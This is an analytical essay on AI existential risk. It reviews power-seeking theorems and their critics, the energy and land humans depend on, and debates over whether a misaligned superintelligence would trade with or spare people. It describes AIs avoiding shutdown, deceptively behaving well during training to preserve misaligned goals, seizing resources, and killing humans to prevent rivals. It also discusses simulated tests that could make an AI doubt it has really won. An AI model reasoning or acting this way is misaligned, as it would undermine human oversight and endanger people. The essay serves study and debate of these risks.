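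In a simplified version of Pac-Man, the player either meets a ghost and dies or reaches a cherry or an apple and survives. Each setting that sends the player to the ghost has two counterparts that send it to fruit, one with the values of the ghost and the cherry swapped and one with the values of the ghost and the apple swapped. At least twice as many settings therefore lead to survival as to death. The same method gives the three-to-one ratio in the robot example. It also covers programs that learn by trial and error and a crude rule that picks the ghost only when a six-position dial is set to 1, but not a program that goes to the ghost whatever its settings.

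Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects treasure. An older learning algorithm called DQN never finds its way out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could make it leave. A better explorer can be redirected by changing the rewards. It stays in the first room if the key there earns more than a sword farther on, and leaves if the two rewards are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become easier to redirect as they improve, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power. On this view, a weak system that lets people switch it off gives little evidence that its goals are safe, because it could not have carried out a plan to stop them.

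Whether most settings favor survival depends on what the rewards are attached to, as another of Turner and Tadepalli's examples shows. The player in *Montezuma's Revenge* has five possible first moves. Suppose that four of them are fatal. If the settings attach rewards directly to moves, those that lead to death outnumber those that lead to survival by four to one. If they attach rewards to the screen the player sees a thousand steps later, most settings lead to survival, because a living player can reach many more screens. Turner and Tadepalli consider the first kind of system less worrying but also less useful, since people want machines they can direct at results. That is a fair point about what people will build, but the mathematics still leads to opposite conclusions for the two descriptions, and someone has to decide which one fits a given machine.

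In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extend the argument to trained agents. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of them. They then prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can choose to do so.

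A robot trained in only one warehouse has received no rewards for anything in the building next door. Many goals fit its training equally well but differ over what should happen in the second building, and counting those goals is more relevant than counting every imaginable goal. But to call an outcome "likely", we still need some view of which compatible goals training tends to produce. If training strongly favoured goals that led robots to accept shutdown, we would learn little from counting the alternatives.

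### What the wider argument needs

The theorems are meant to support part of a longer argument, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) made in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. In Thorstad's presentation, it has six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
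4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth premises. If power helps with nearly every goal, then it is hard to find a useful goal that gives an AI no reason to seek it. Thorstad objects that "instrumental convergence" covers three claims of very different strength. He calls them Goal Realization, Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:

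| Claim | What it means for power |
|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Having power would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals. |
| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power. |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | They would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. |

Carlsmith's conclusion requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which the other two claims don't imply, as Thorstad's examples of the bank and the salary showed.

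Assuming that the agent is misaligned doesn't complete the argument either. Thorstad points out that even an AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned. To be dangerous in the way the argument requires, an AI must either give far too little weight to people losing control of their future, or value something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs that loss. In the terms of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, either Δ is too small or the gain elsewhere is too large. Thorstad doubts that training will go that far wrong, partly because language models already show considerable moral understanding.

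### Three objections to the theorems

Thorstad first objects that Turner's theorems support the wrong premise. They suggest that agents would resist being switched off. This helps to answer someone who says that we could unplug an AI that was trying to take over, but it doesn't show that an AI would try to take over. Also, wanting power in Turner's sense only means wanting to be in a good position to achieve one's goals, so an agent could want power in order to save whales.

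A defender of the theorem might reply that agents keep their options open by taking as many resources as possible and preventing people from interfering. But disempowering people can also close options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to deal with, and agents might value open options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. Both are good objections to the theorem, though an agent that people keep threatening to switch off has a reason to weaken those people, and that reason gets stronger the more the agent has to lose.

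Thorstad's second objection is that the supposed danger would be too easy to remove. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave Dreamland. In the robot example, suppose that Dreamland contains 97 lasting outcomes, one for each number of sheep, and the only others are the workshop, the library and the garden. If each of the 100 outcomes is equally likely to be best, 97 robots in 100 will enter Dreamland.

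Defenders of the theorem must either accept this result, and with it that engineers could make most agents safe by adding enough sheep, or reply that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep states as much the same. If they choose the second option, they can no longer predict what the agent will prefer from the number of states. But the argument that agents avoid shutdown relied on that number, because it counted shutdown as one outcome against many.

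A sensible agent probably would regard the sheep states as much the same, but a physical Dreamland would be less harmless than the model's. Its states would have to run on a computer, so a robot that wanted to count 57 sheep for ever would have a reason to secure the electricity supply before it went in. Dreamland is safe only because the model stipulates that nothing outside can disturb it. Adding sheep states would therefore be a poor safety measure, though this doesn't rescue the counting argument.

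The third objection is that counting the ways to rearrange an agent's values does not show which values an actual agent is likely to have. Thorstad considers a man who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these options at 1, −100, −150 and −500. As with the robot's four outcomes, 18 of the 24 ways to rearrange those numbers make one of the crimes the best option. It would be absurd to conclude that the man is lucky not to be a criminal, or that three in four people like him would be criminals. His upbringing and capacity to learn made some arrangements far more likely than others, and adding more crimes to the list would not make him more dangerous.

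Krakovna and Kramar's work partly answers the critics, because it counts only goals that training allows. How well it answers them depends on how much training leaves open. A person's upbringing teaches them thoroughly not to rob or murder, but no AI has had practice in a situation where it could overpower everyone.

### Randomly chosen desires

In the draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?*, J. Dmitri Gallow grants for the sake of argument that the desires of a superintelligence, Sia, would be a random sample of all possible desires, and asks what she would do if she were perfectly rational. In the model, every complete way the world could turn out has the same expected appeal to her, and how much she likes one is independent of how much she likes another.

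In a single choice between two acts, such as taking people's land or leaving it alone, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. When there are more options or more stages, Gallow finds three biases.

The first bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act has a guaranteed outcome, a second has two equally likely outcomes, and a third has four. If Sia's desires follow a bell curve, she chooses them about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of the time. Averaging over several outcomes pulls an act's expected value towards the middle, so the act with the guaranteed outcome is more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst.

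Sia also tends to keep her present desires. Suppose she will later choose between A and B, and changing her desires would make her choose A. If she prefers A now, the change makes no difference, but if she prefers B, it would make her give up B.

The third bias is towards acts that leave more choices for later. If Sia can take one of 100 prizes, offered one per day, only one plan takes the first prize and all the others begin by waiting. An agent that picks a plan and sticks to it will therefore almost certainly wait on the first day. This is very close to Turner's result about shutdown. Gallow notes that the argument is more complicated for agents that can't commit to a plan in advance.

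Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. If Sia, Gallow's hypothetical AI, improved her own mind, she might leave more to chance, because she wouldn't know what she would choose afterwards. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many things, but it doesn't follow that becoming one is worth the time and the risk of failure. Similarly, Sia may prefer to keep calculating digits of π without stopping to take people apart for resources.

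These results depend heavily on setting the value of each possible world separately. A machine that wants paperclips values worlds with similar numbers of paperclips about equally, and extra metal improves its prospects in many of them at once. Random desires have no such pattern, so the model leaves out much of what makes resources useful. Gallow's conclusion is therefore stronger as a reply to people who argue from complete ignorance of an AI's goals than as a forecast for machines trained to produce things.

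### Where power does predict behaviour

Tarsney thinks the critics have shown that the convergence thesis lacks support but haven't shown that it is false, and he tries to recover what is true in it. He describes an agent's position by the set of *lotteries* it can choose from, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An agent with a larger set has more power.

If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, an agent with a randomly generated objective is more likely to choose the larger set. It will almost certainly do so if the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent could slightly improve its chances of getting anything it wanted. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to giving an agent this advantage, though he admits that this is quite idealised.

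Gallow had warned that such results can be true by definition. If power means the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then it is useful, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney answers that agents would also give something up to gain power. Suppose an agent expects to score 0.6 with the power it has and 0.8 with more, but would score 0 if it tried to gain more and failed. It should try if the chance of failure is below 25 per cent.

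Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover all such choices. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can be in one of two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a chance of one in six.

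| Agent | Expected score if it rules one out | Expected score if it favours one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes score 1, one scores 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome scores 1, three score 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants to avoid the worst outcome, while the second wants a better chance of the best one. Unless we know which kind of agent we have, we can't say which position it would choose, and neither position is simply more powerful.

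An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No maximiser could be in a better position. If the best outcome scores 1 and failure scores 0, an agent that expects only 0.2 otherwise should try for absolute power even at a 79 per cent risk of failure. An agent that already expects 0.95 should try only if the risk is below 5 per cent. Agents would value nearly absolute power almost as much. But if future AIs live among many rivals of similar strength, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things they want, the thesis may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

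Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from someone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. When people and machines want different things and neither will give way, one side's power does partly reduce the other's, but Tarsney leaves the exact conditions for future work.

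### What defenders can still say

Tarsney notes that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is alarming. An agent might dislike seeking power in itself, but he suggests that if we know nothing about its goals, a liking for power is as likely as an aversion to it, so the usefulness of power would still make the agent more likely to seek power than not. Such an aversion would protect people only if developers could produce it reliably.

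Carlsmith answers the charge that fears of AI are based on human nature by saying that his argument relies only on the usefulness of power. He accepts that it may not be very hard to train systems not to seek power in unintended ways, since developers would be trying to do this and evolution was not. He is therefore closer to Thorstad than their conclusions suggest, and they disagree mostly about how well that training will work.

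*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to think that, among the goals that fit its rewards, training may favour dangerous ones. An AI with a misaligned goal would behave well during training because it expected its supervisors to penalise anything else. Its good behaviour would earn high rewards, which would strengthen the misaligned goal. This mechanism requires an AI that already has a far-reaching misaligned goal and understands its situation, so it explains how such a goal could survive training better than it explains where the goal would come from.

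### The unproved link

The argument's weak point is the step from an agent having a use for more resources to its taking so much that people go without. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent that is indifferent to people, and can gain by taking what they live on, will take some of it. Turner's results give some reason to think that such an agent would also resist being switched off. But no theorem shows that the AIs we build will care so little about people, compared with what they could gain, that they would take enough to ruin us.

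More elaborate counting is unlikely to supply the missing proof. A count yields a probability only after someone has decided which outcomes to treat as separate and which goals to treat as equally likely, and Dreamland and the five moves in *Montezuma's Revenge* show how much those choices can change the answer. The 50 per cent in Tarsney's reply therefore can't come from the theorems alone. Neither can Thorstad's more hopeful view that a superintelligence would reliably conclude that it should remove itself rather than disempower humanity. He assumes that it would have learned reasonably good values from imperfect training, and neither side can settle by mathematics whether it would.

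## The energy, land and matter that human life depends on

How much an AI would have to take before people died is partly a question of physics, which the theorems about power don't cover. The answer is very different for human bodies than for the things that keep them alive.

### Bodies as raw material

Humanity weighs about 4.3 × 10^11 kg, based on about 8 billion people at an average of 54 kg each, children included (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025, *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*). Earth's mass is about 6 × 10^24 kg, according to a Macmillan textbook table, so human bodies make up less than a ten-trillionth of the planet. The crust alone has nearly 60 billion times their mass. Adding cattle and other domesticated mammals raises the total to only about 1.1 × 10^12 kg, as estimated in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850*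 (2025).

Bodies aren't a rich source of any useful element either. They are mostly oxygen, carbon and hydrogen, and the carbon dioxide in the air holds roughly ten thousand times as much carbon as all human bodies combined. Yudkowsky's sentence is literally true of an AI that processed all the matter on Earth, since it would eventually get to people, but we would probably have died of something else long before then.

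### Food, sunlight and land

A human body runs on about 100 watts, as Yudkowsky notes in the MIRI essay on sunlight. That is a little over 2,000 kilocalories of food a day, or about 800 gigawatts (GW) for everyone alive. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that walking uses 50 GW worldwide, about a tenth of the energy in people's food, which implies a total of 500 GW. Their energy figures could be off by a factor of three, so the two estimates are compatible.

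Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, more than 200,000 times the power that all human bodies use. But we can't eat sunlight, and crops store only a small part of the light that falls on them. Farm animals then use up most of the energy in their feed. Livestock occupy 26 per cent of all land, and their feed takes up 33 per cent of arable land, according to *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships*.

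Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that about 10^7 joules of sunlight reach a square metre of land each day. At that rate, the land that livestock occupy receives roughly 5,000 times the energy in all the food people eat. So 800 GW would be enough to feed us only if something could make food without farms, and we would starve if an AI took the farmland and left us that much electricity.

They also estimate that plants and other living things hold around 10^8 joules of chemical energy per square metre of land. The same area receives that much energy from sunlight in ten days. Solar panels that turn a fifth of the light into electricity would collect as much in 50 days and keep working for years. An AI would therefore have less reason to destroy the biosphere for its stored energy than for the land it occupies.

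People have already done something similar to other species by clearing the land they live on. About 70 per cent of the deforested part of the Amazon is now pasture, and ranchers who clear forest usually want the land rather than the animals living there. The comparison is imperfect, because people have also hunted many species for their bodies, but it shows that taking land can kill animals even when nobody wants them dead.

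### Heating the planet by accident

An AI could also make Earth uninhabitable without taking any farmland. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how much a planet warms as its industry grows. Their formula is

ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1.

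Here ΔT is the warming, T₀ is the temperature without industry and Q is the extra heat in watts per square metre, averaged over the whole planet. S is the strength of sunlight at Earth's distance, 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the share of it that Earth reflects, about 0.3. The power of one-quarter appears because a body radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature.

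Averaged over day and night and the whole globe, Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre. Suppose industry releases an extra 10 per cent of that, or about 24 watts. Earth then has to radiate 1.1 times as much as before, so its temperature rises by a factor of 1.1^(1/4), which is about 1.024. Seen from space, Earth radiates like a body at 254 kelvin (K), and 2.4 per cent of that is about 6 K. Balbi and Lingam apply the formula to the average surface temperature of 288 K, which gives about 7 K. (A kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius.)

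World energy use in 2022 was about 180,000 terawatt-hours, or 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, so the 10 per cent case requires about 600 times as much. Reaching that level would take more than 300 years at 2 per cent growth a year, which is close to the average of the industrial era. It would take about 67 years at 10 per cent, and about 9 years if energy use doubled every year. The two faster rates are assumptions about an economy in which machines build more machines, and no economy has yet grown that fast for long.

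| Surface warming | What it might do | Extra heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of 2022 energy use | Years at 10% growth | Years at yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | Cause a global collapse of biodiversity | 9% | about 500 | 65 | 9 |
| 12 K | Make large areas too hot for people and most other mammals | 18% | about 1,050 | 73 | 10 |
| 42 K | Start the loss of Earth's water to space | 72% | about 4,300 | 88 | 12 |

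Balbi and Lingam take the thresholds in the table from other research. The first is the least certain because it comes from simulations of how extinctions spread through food webs. With yearly doubling, the first and last thresholds are only about three years apart.

The formula leaves out feedbacks. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Balbi and Lingam therefore expect real warming to be greater than their formula gives. When they tested it on a case that climate scientists had already simulated, it gave 0.36 K of warming, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K.

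But the sea would delay the warming. The IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, reports that the ocean has taken up 91 per cent of the heat Earth has gained since 1971. So industry would take nine years to release that much heat, and the temperature would rise later. If energy use were still doubling every year, the delay wouldn't help much.

None of this is happening yet. Waste heat is now tiny compared with the effect of greenhouse gases. The IPCC finds that between 2006 and 2018 Earth gained heat at about 20 times the rate at which people used energy in 2018.

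A human economy on this path would have good reason to stop early, because heat harms people. Machines can tolerate more heat. Under the laws of thermodynamics, an engine that takes in heat at 800 K can turn at most 64 per cent of it into work when its surroundings are at 288 K, and 59 per cent when they are at 330 K, the last threshold in the table. An AI that was indifferent to us might accept that loss in order to keep growing, and everyone could die even if its plans had nothing to do with people.

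### Sunlight instead of reactors

An AI could reduce the heating by running its industry on sunlight, most of which would have warmed Earth anyway. In Balbi and Lingam's idealised case, the panels are perfectly black and convert all the light they receive. They add only 30 per cent as much heat as reactors supplying the same energy, because they warm the planet only by absorbing light that it would otherwise have reflected. Real panels convert much less of the light, so they need more area for the same output and lose much of this advantage.

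Solar panels also take up land. To collect as much energy as in the 10 per cent case, perfect panels would have to cover 7 per cent of Earth's surface, equal to about a quarter of the land. Panels that converted a fifth of the light would need 35 per cent, which is more than all the land on Earth, so some would have to float on the sea. An AI that chose panels instead of reactors, which would overheat our farms, might build the panels on farmland.

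Air is plentiful as a material, but it is easy to spoil because there is so little of it compared with rock. The atmosphere has less than a millionth of Earth's mass, and the crust is about 5,000 times as massive as the atmosphere. Industry can release carbon dioxide from rock, as cement-making does from limestone. If industry on a vast scale released a thousandth of a per cent of the crust's mass as carbon dioxide, it would emit some 75 times as much of the gas as the air holds now. That would put us in serious trouble even if the AI had no use for air.

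### An AI confined to Earth

The argument about resources changes a great deal once an AI can build things in space. Until then, it has to put its solar panels and release its waste heat on Earth, so its needs overlap with ours. If its industry keeps growing, it will reach limits that matter to us.

This stage is enough for the energy-harvesting AIs in the 2010 paper from Yudkowsky's institute, Minsky's program for the Riemann hypothesis, and Cohen and Hutter's competition for every usable joule on Earth. None of these scenarios requires an AI that would fight over the last billionth of its supply, but all of them require the AI's industry to become enormous while people fail to stop it. People have the best chance of stopping an AI that is confined to Earth, which may still depend on them for chips, repairs and fuel.

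Today's AI is nowhere near this scale. The International Energy Agency estimates that all data centres, including those not used for AI, consumed about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. That is an average of 47 GW, or about 0.2 per cent of the world's total energy use and less than a two-millionth of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Data centres' electricity use has grown since then.

Data centres compete with homes and factories for electricity in some places, but people, not an AI taking resources for its own goals, decide where to build them and how much power they get. A town that loses out can take the matter up with a company, a utility or a government, any of which can reverse the decision.

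### An AI with access to space

Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with an area of πr², where r is Earth's radius. At Earth's distance d, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth's share of the light is therefore

πr² / (4πd²) = r² / (4d²).

Earth receives about 4.5 × 10^(−10) of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion, taking Earth's radius r as 6.371 × 10^6 metres and its distance from the Sun d as 1.496 × 10^11 metres. Yudkowsky gives the same figure in the MIRI essay and credits OpenAI's o1 with the calculation.

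He imagines a superintelligence building a *Dyson shell*, a structure around the Sun that captures all its light. To spare Earth, it would have to leave a small hole in the shell. Without the hole, Earth might still stay warm, because the shell would have to give off the captured energy as infrared radiation. If the shell lay inside Earth's orbit and radiated evenly, about as much energy would reach Earth as before. But the planet would be dark, and plants can't grow on infrared radiation alone.

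Leaving the hole would preserve Earth much as it is. Keeping human bodies alive would take only the 800 GW, about one part in 500 trillion of the Sun's output, provided the AI also supplied our food. Both shares are so small that the danger comes from the AI wanting all the sunlight and having no reason to give any up, rather than from scarcity in the ordinary sense.

Yudkowsky's 2006 passage about atoms, which describes an AI rearranging the matter of the solar system, belongs to this stage, as do Bostrom's self-copying probes. Both scenarios assume that the AI is already powerful enough to do more or less as it likes, so they don't have to explain how its factories got past human opposition.

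An AI could leave Earth without ruining it first. Lifting a kilogram clear of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 million joules, so lifting a million tonnes takes about 6 × 10^16 joules, less than the world now uses in an hour. Even if launching wasted 95 per cent of the energy, the total would be less than a day's use. A million tonnes of machines that could copy themselves using material from asteroids might then build whatever else the AI needed. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also suggest that computers may be easier to cool and maintain in space.

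An early move into space would ease the pressure on farmland and keep most of the waste heat away from Earth, but the AI could still have a reason to use Earth. People could therefore be unharmed in the first stage, because the AI's industry never grew very large on Earth, and still lose their sunlight in the second stage.

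## Whether a powerful AI would trade with people or spare them

An AI that could build a shell around the Sun to capture its energy would lose less than a billionth of that energy by letting sunlight reach Earth. Many people find it hard to believe that it would kill everyone for so little. Some expect it to leave us alone because there is plenty for everyone, and some think it would do better by trading with us. Others think it would care about us slightly, which might be enough if sparing us takes so little energy.

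### Plenty for everyone

A newer version of Frank Tipler's argument from abundance is popular among "effective accelerationists", who want AI development to go faster. Yudkowsky's 2024 reply, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of about $170 billion. Earth receives a fraction of the Sun's light equivalent to $77.18 of that fortune, an amount Arnault won't send you even though he wouldn't notice the loss.

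Yudkowsky argues that Arnault's wealth has very little to do with whether he would spend $77 on you. Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, and so could someone far poorer. Even if he spent his money on random things, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases. There are many more things than that to spend $77 on, so he would probably never get to you.

Yudkowsky uses the Arnault analogy only to dispute the inference from "the Solar System is large" to "a misaligned AI will leave us alone". He isn't claiming that Arnault has never done any good, and the analogy doesn't show that a superintelligence would care nothing for people. If the AI did care about us, the Solar System wouldn't need to be large, because a small part of the sunlight that already falls on Earth would keep us alive.

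Some readers thought he had picked a bad example. One estimated that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, which is roughly 0.06 per cent of $170 billion and more than a million times Earth's share. Anyone who guessed from Arnault's wealth that he would give some of it away would have been right, but the guess works because he is a person, and most people have some concern for others.

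Another reader objected that we wouldn't be asking the AI for a gift. Suppose you own a company that earns $77 a year. Arnault seizes it, builds it into an empire, and you ask him to keep paying you the $77 so that you don't starve. Most people would find that much harder to refuse than a request for a gift. But the difference matters only to an agent that treats taking something as worse than not giving it, as Thorstad does when he won't rob a bank, and not to one that judges only how the world ends up. An AI with abundant resources would give up little by sparing people, but it would still need a reason to do so.

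### Trade and comparative advantage

J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser, who wrote about machine ethics in the 2000s, thought a powerful AI would have a selfish reason to get along with us, because cooperation and trade would serve its goals better than conflict. The best support for this is the economist David Ricardo's principle of *comparative advantage*, that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

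Yudkowsky accepts the principle and illustrates it with two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours to make them and Sylvania needs 50. Freedonia makes both faster, but its advantage is greater for buns. In the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Both therefore gain if Freedonia gives Sylvania two buns for each hot dog.

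Suppose Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs in 25 hours, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours. Freedonia then trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, so each country has 30 of both. Compared with making everything itself, Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five. By the same reasoning, an AI that outperformed people at every job could still gain by hiring them for the jobs where its lead was smallest.

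But Ricardo's principle compares trading with leaving each other alone, and the stronger party may also be able to seize what the weaker one has. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If having Sylvania's fields would save Freedonia five hours, it does better to seize them whenever the conquest takes less than four hours of work. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European settlement of the Americas. The principle didn't guarantee that Europeans would gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land, because the land could be worth more to the settlers than the labour of the people living on it.

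The principle also assumes that both parties will continue to exist, whatever their work is worth. After cars arrived, a horse's work was often worth less than its hay, and some horses were sent to the glue factory. Soares makes a similar point in *But why would the AI kill us*. The horses that remain are kept mostly because people like them. We keep cows partly because we don't know how to turn their matter into something more useful, and Soares expects their numbers to fall if people learn to grow meat in laboratories. He thinks a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into better trading partners.

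Soares and Yudkowsky claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, that humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem. That seems right for an AI that can build whatever workers it needs, but it is less clear for one that still depends on people to run its power stations and repair its machines.

### When trade keeps people alive

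People who own land could live on rent even if their labour earned too little to feed them. Suppose an AI can get 50 units of output a year from a plot of land, while the person living there can earn only 1 unit by working and needs 5 to buy food. That person starves if the AI owns the land, even if it pays a fair wage. But if the person owns the land, they can rent it to the AI for 4 units or more, which together with their wage is enough to buy food, provided somebody still grows it.

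Owning land helps people only if the AI can't easily ignore their ownership. The AI won't pay more in rent than the land is worth to it, or more than it would cost to take the land and hold it by force.

| Yearly cost of taking and holding the land | Highest rent the AI will pay | Owner's highest income, with wages | Enough for food? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | Just |
| 20 | 20 | 21 | Yes |
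| 60 | 50 | 51 | Yes |

Trade protects people if the AI would lose more by robbing them than by keeping them alive. This could be the case if people were roughly as powerful as the AI, because they could fight back or wreck what it was trying to take. Enforceable rights could also protect them, if courts, armies or other AIs reliably punished theft.

The protection also has to last. If seizing the land costs 20 units once and renting it costs 6 units a year, seizing it is cheaper by the fourth year. An AI that is becoming stronger also has a reason to honour an agreement now and break it later. The legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have proposed giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue, partly so that they would have something to lose from a conflict with us. This could work well while human courts can still enforce the contracts, but people most need the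 protection when courts no longer can.

Some critics of Yudkowsky's essay think that stage may be long. If AIs improve gradually, they may find it useful for many years to compromise with people and with each other. One critic also objected that killing people would always take some effort, since they would resist, and their atoms might not be worth it. Defenders replied that Yudkowsky has in mind an AI with nanotechnology, which could kill everyone before anyone knew they were under attack. For such an AI, killing people would take almost no effort. The disagreement is then about how capable the AI would be, as it was with Caplan, and comparative advantage doesn't settle that.

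Other AIs might enforce our property rights. An AI known for robbing the people who made it might struggle to find partners, because it might rob them too. But AIs could also agree to respect one another's property and not ours.

Another problem is fraud. One reader asked how anyone could give dogs property rights, since a dog couldn't tell when it was being cheated. People understand contracts much better than dogs do, but an AI that far outperformed us might persuade us to give up our land without breaking any law. Rights would prevent this only if they limited what we could sign away.

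### Soares on complete indifference

In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares asks what would happen if an AI cared nothing for people or other living things. His first answer, which he and Benson-Tilsen also gave Tipler, is that the AI would take the energy here as well as the energy elsewhere.

Soares also argues that a superintelligence would have a reason to kill people apart from taking their resources, because people who had just built one superintelligence could build another that might be a serious rival. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever and stopping every attempt.

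Carl Shulman, who had co-written the 2010 paper from Yudkowsky's institute, disagreed in the comments. He argued that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human, and that they would use little energy compared with what keeps a human body running. The guards would use the same technology as the rest of the AI's society. If he is right, the threat of a rival gives a powerful AI very little reason to kill people, though it would give more reason to a weaker AI that couldn't be sure of its guards.

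Soares accepts that an AI would let people live if it enjoyed having them around. But he thinks making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals.

### Christiano on slight care

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, gave the most detailed reply to Soares. He thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but put the chance at about 50 per cent rather than 99. He complained that Soares had not tried to put numbers on the argument. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by somewhere between a billionth and a trillionth.

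He thought an AI's largest loss from sparing people would be delay. Building industry as fast as possible would wreck our habitat, and he guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow the AI down by about a month rather than a year. A month is about a sixty-billionth of the roughly 5 billion years the Sun will keep shining.

Sparing people would take so little of a powerful AI's resources that even a tiny preference about them could decide what the AI does. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and sees no good reason to be confident that none of them would favour the civilisation that built it.

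Christiano developed the point in a second exchange with Soares. Humans are the only highly intelligent beings we have observed, and he estimated that they would collectively spend more than a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want. Nobody designed humans to do this, whereas AIs learn from human writing and their developers reward them for being considerate. One example is weak evidence, but Christiano thought it still counted heavily against near-certainty that AIs would be a million times less kind than humans.

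He also thinks an AI might spare people without caring about them. If humans somewhere keep control of their AIs, they could run simulations in which an AI believes it has defeated humanity, and reward it if it behaves kindly. An AI that had really won could not be sure it wasn't in one of these tests. If it gave this a one-in-a-million chance, and the reward was worth a thousandth of all its resources, being kind would have an expected value of a billionth of its resources. That is about twice what it would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight. The argument is strange, and it fails if humans have no chance of controlling such AIs anywhere, but it shows how small a reason might be enough for an AI to spare people.

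### How slight care becomes a share of resources

An AI that cares slightly about people would leave them a small share of resources only if its preferences combine that care with its other goals in the right way. In the earlier example with 100 units of energy, people got nothing under simple addition, even at a weight of 0.99, but under logarithms they got a share of w/(1 + w), where w is the weight. If an AI with the Sun's whole output had logarithmic preferences, a weight of a billionth would give people about twice the sunlight Earth receives now.

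Christiano's argument therefore depends on the AI valuing ten times the resources less than ten times as much. Many human preferences are like this. Hardly anyone would kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy, even someone who usually adds up costs and benefits. But an AI that cares about people "a little" wouldn't necessarily have such preferences.

The AI would also have to care enough about people to cover the full cost of keeping them alive. Suppose it would spend the equivalent of one dollar to keep you alive. If it is already taking Earth apart, the planet would no longer provide air, food and a safe place to live for free. The AI would have to build you a habitat in space, which would cost much more than a dollar.

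### Christiano's other routes to human deaths

Christiano's estimate of 50 per cent is still very high. He thinks indifference is a less likely cause of death than any of three others:

- **War between AIs.** An AI fighting a rival may need to grow quickly or seize what people have. A few days' delay costs society as a whole almost nothing in the long run, but it could decide who wins. Christiano thought this was the most likely way for humanity to die after a takeover.
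- **A takeover by weak AIs.** They might threaten people and carry out the threats, or find that they couldn't make people harmless without killing them.
- **Preferences that conflict with our survival.** An AI might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or might simply dislike people. It might also be very impatient.

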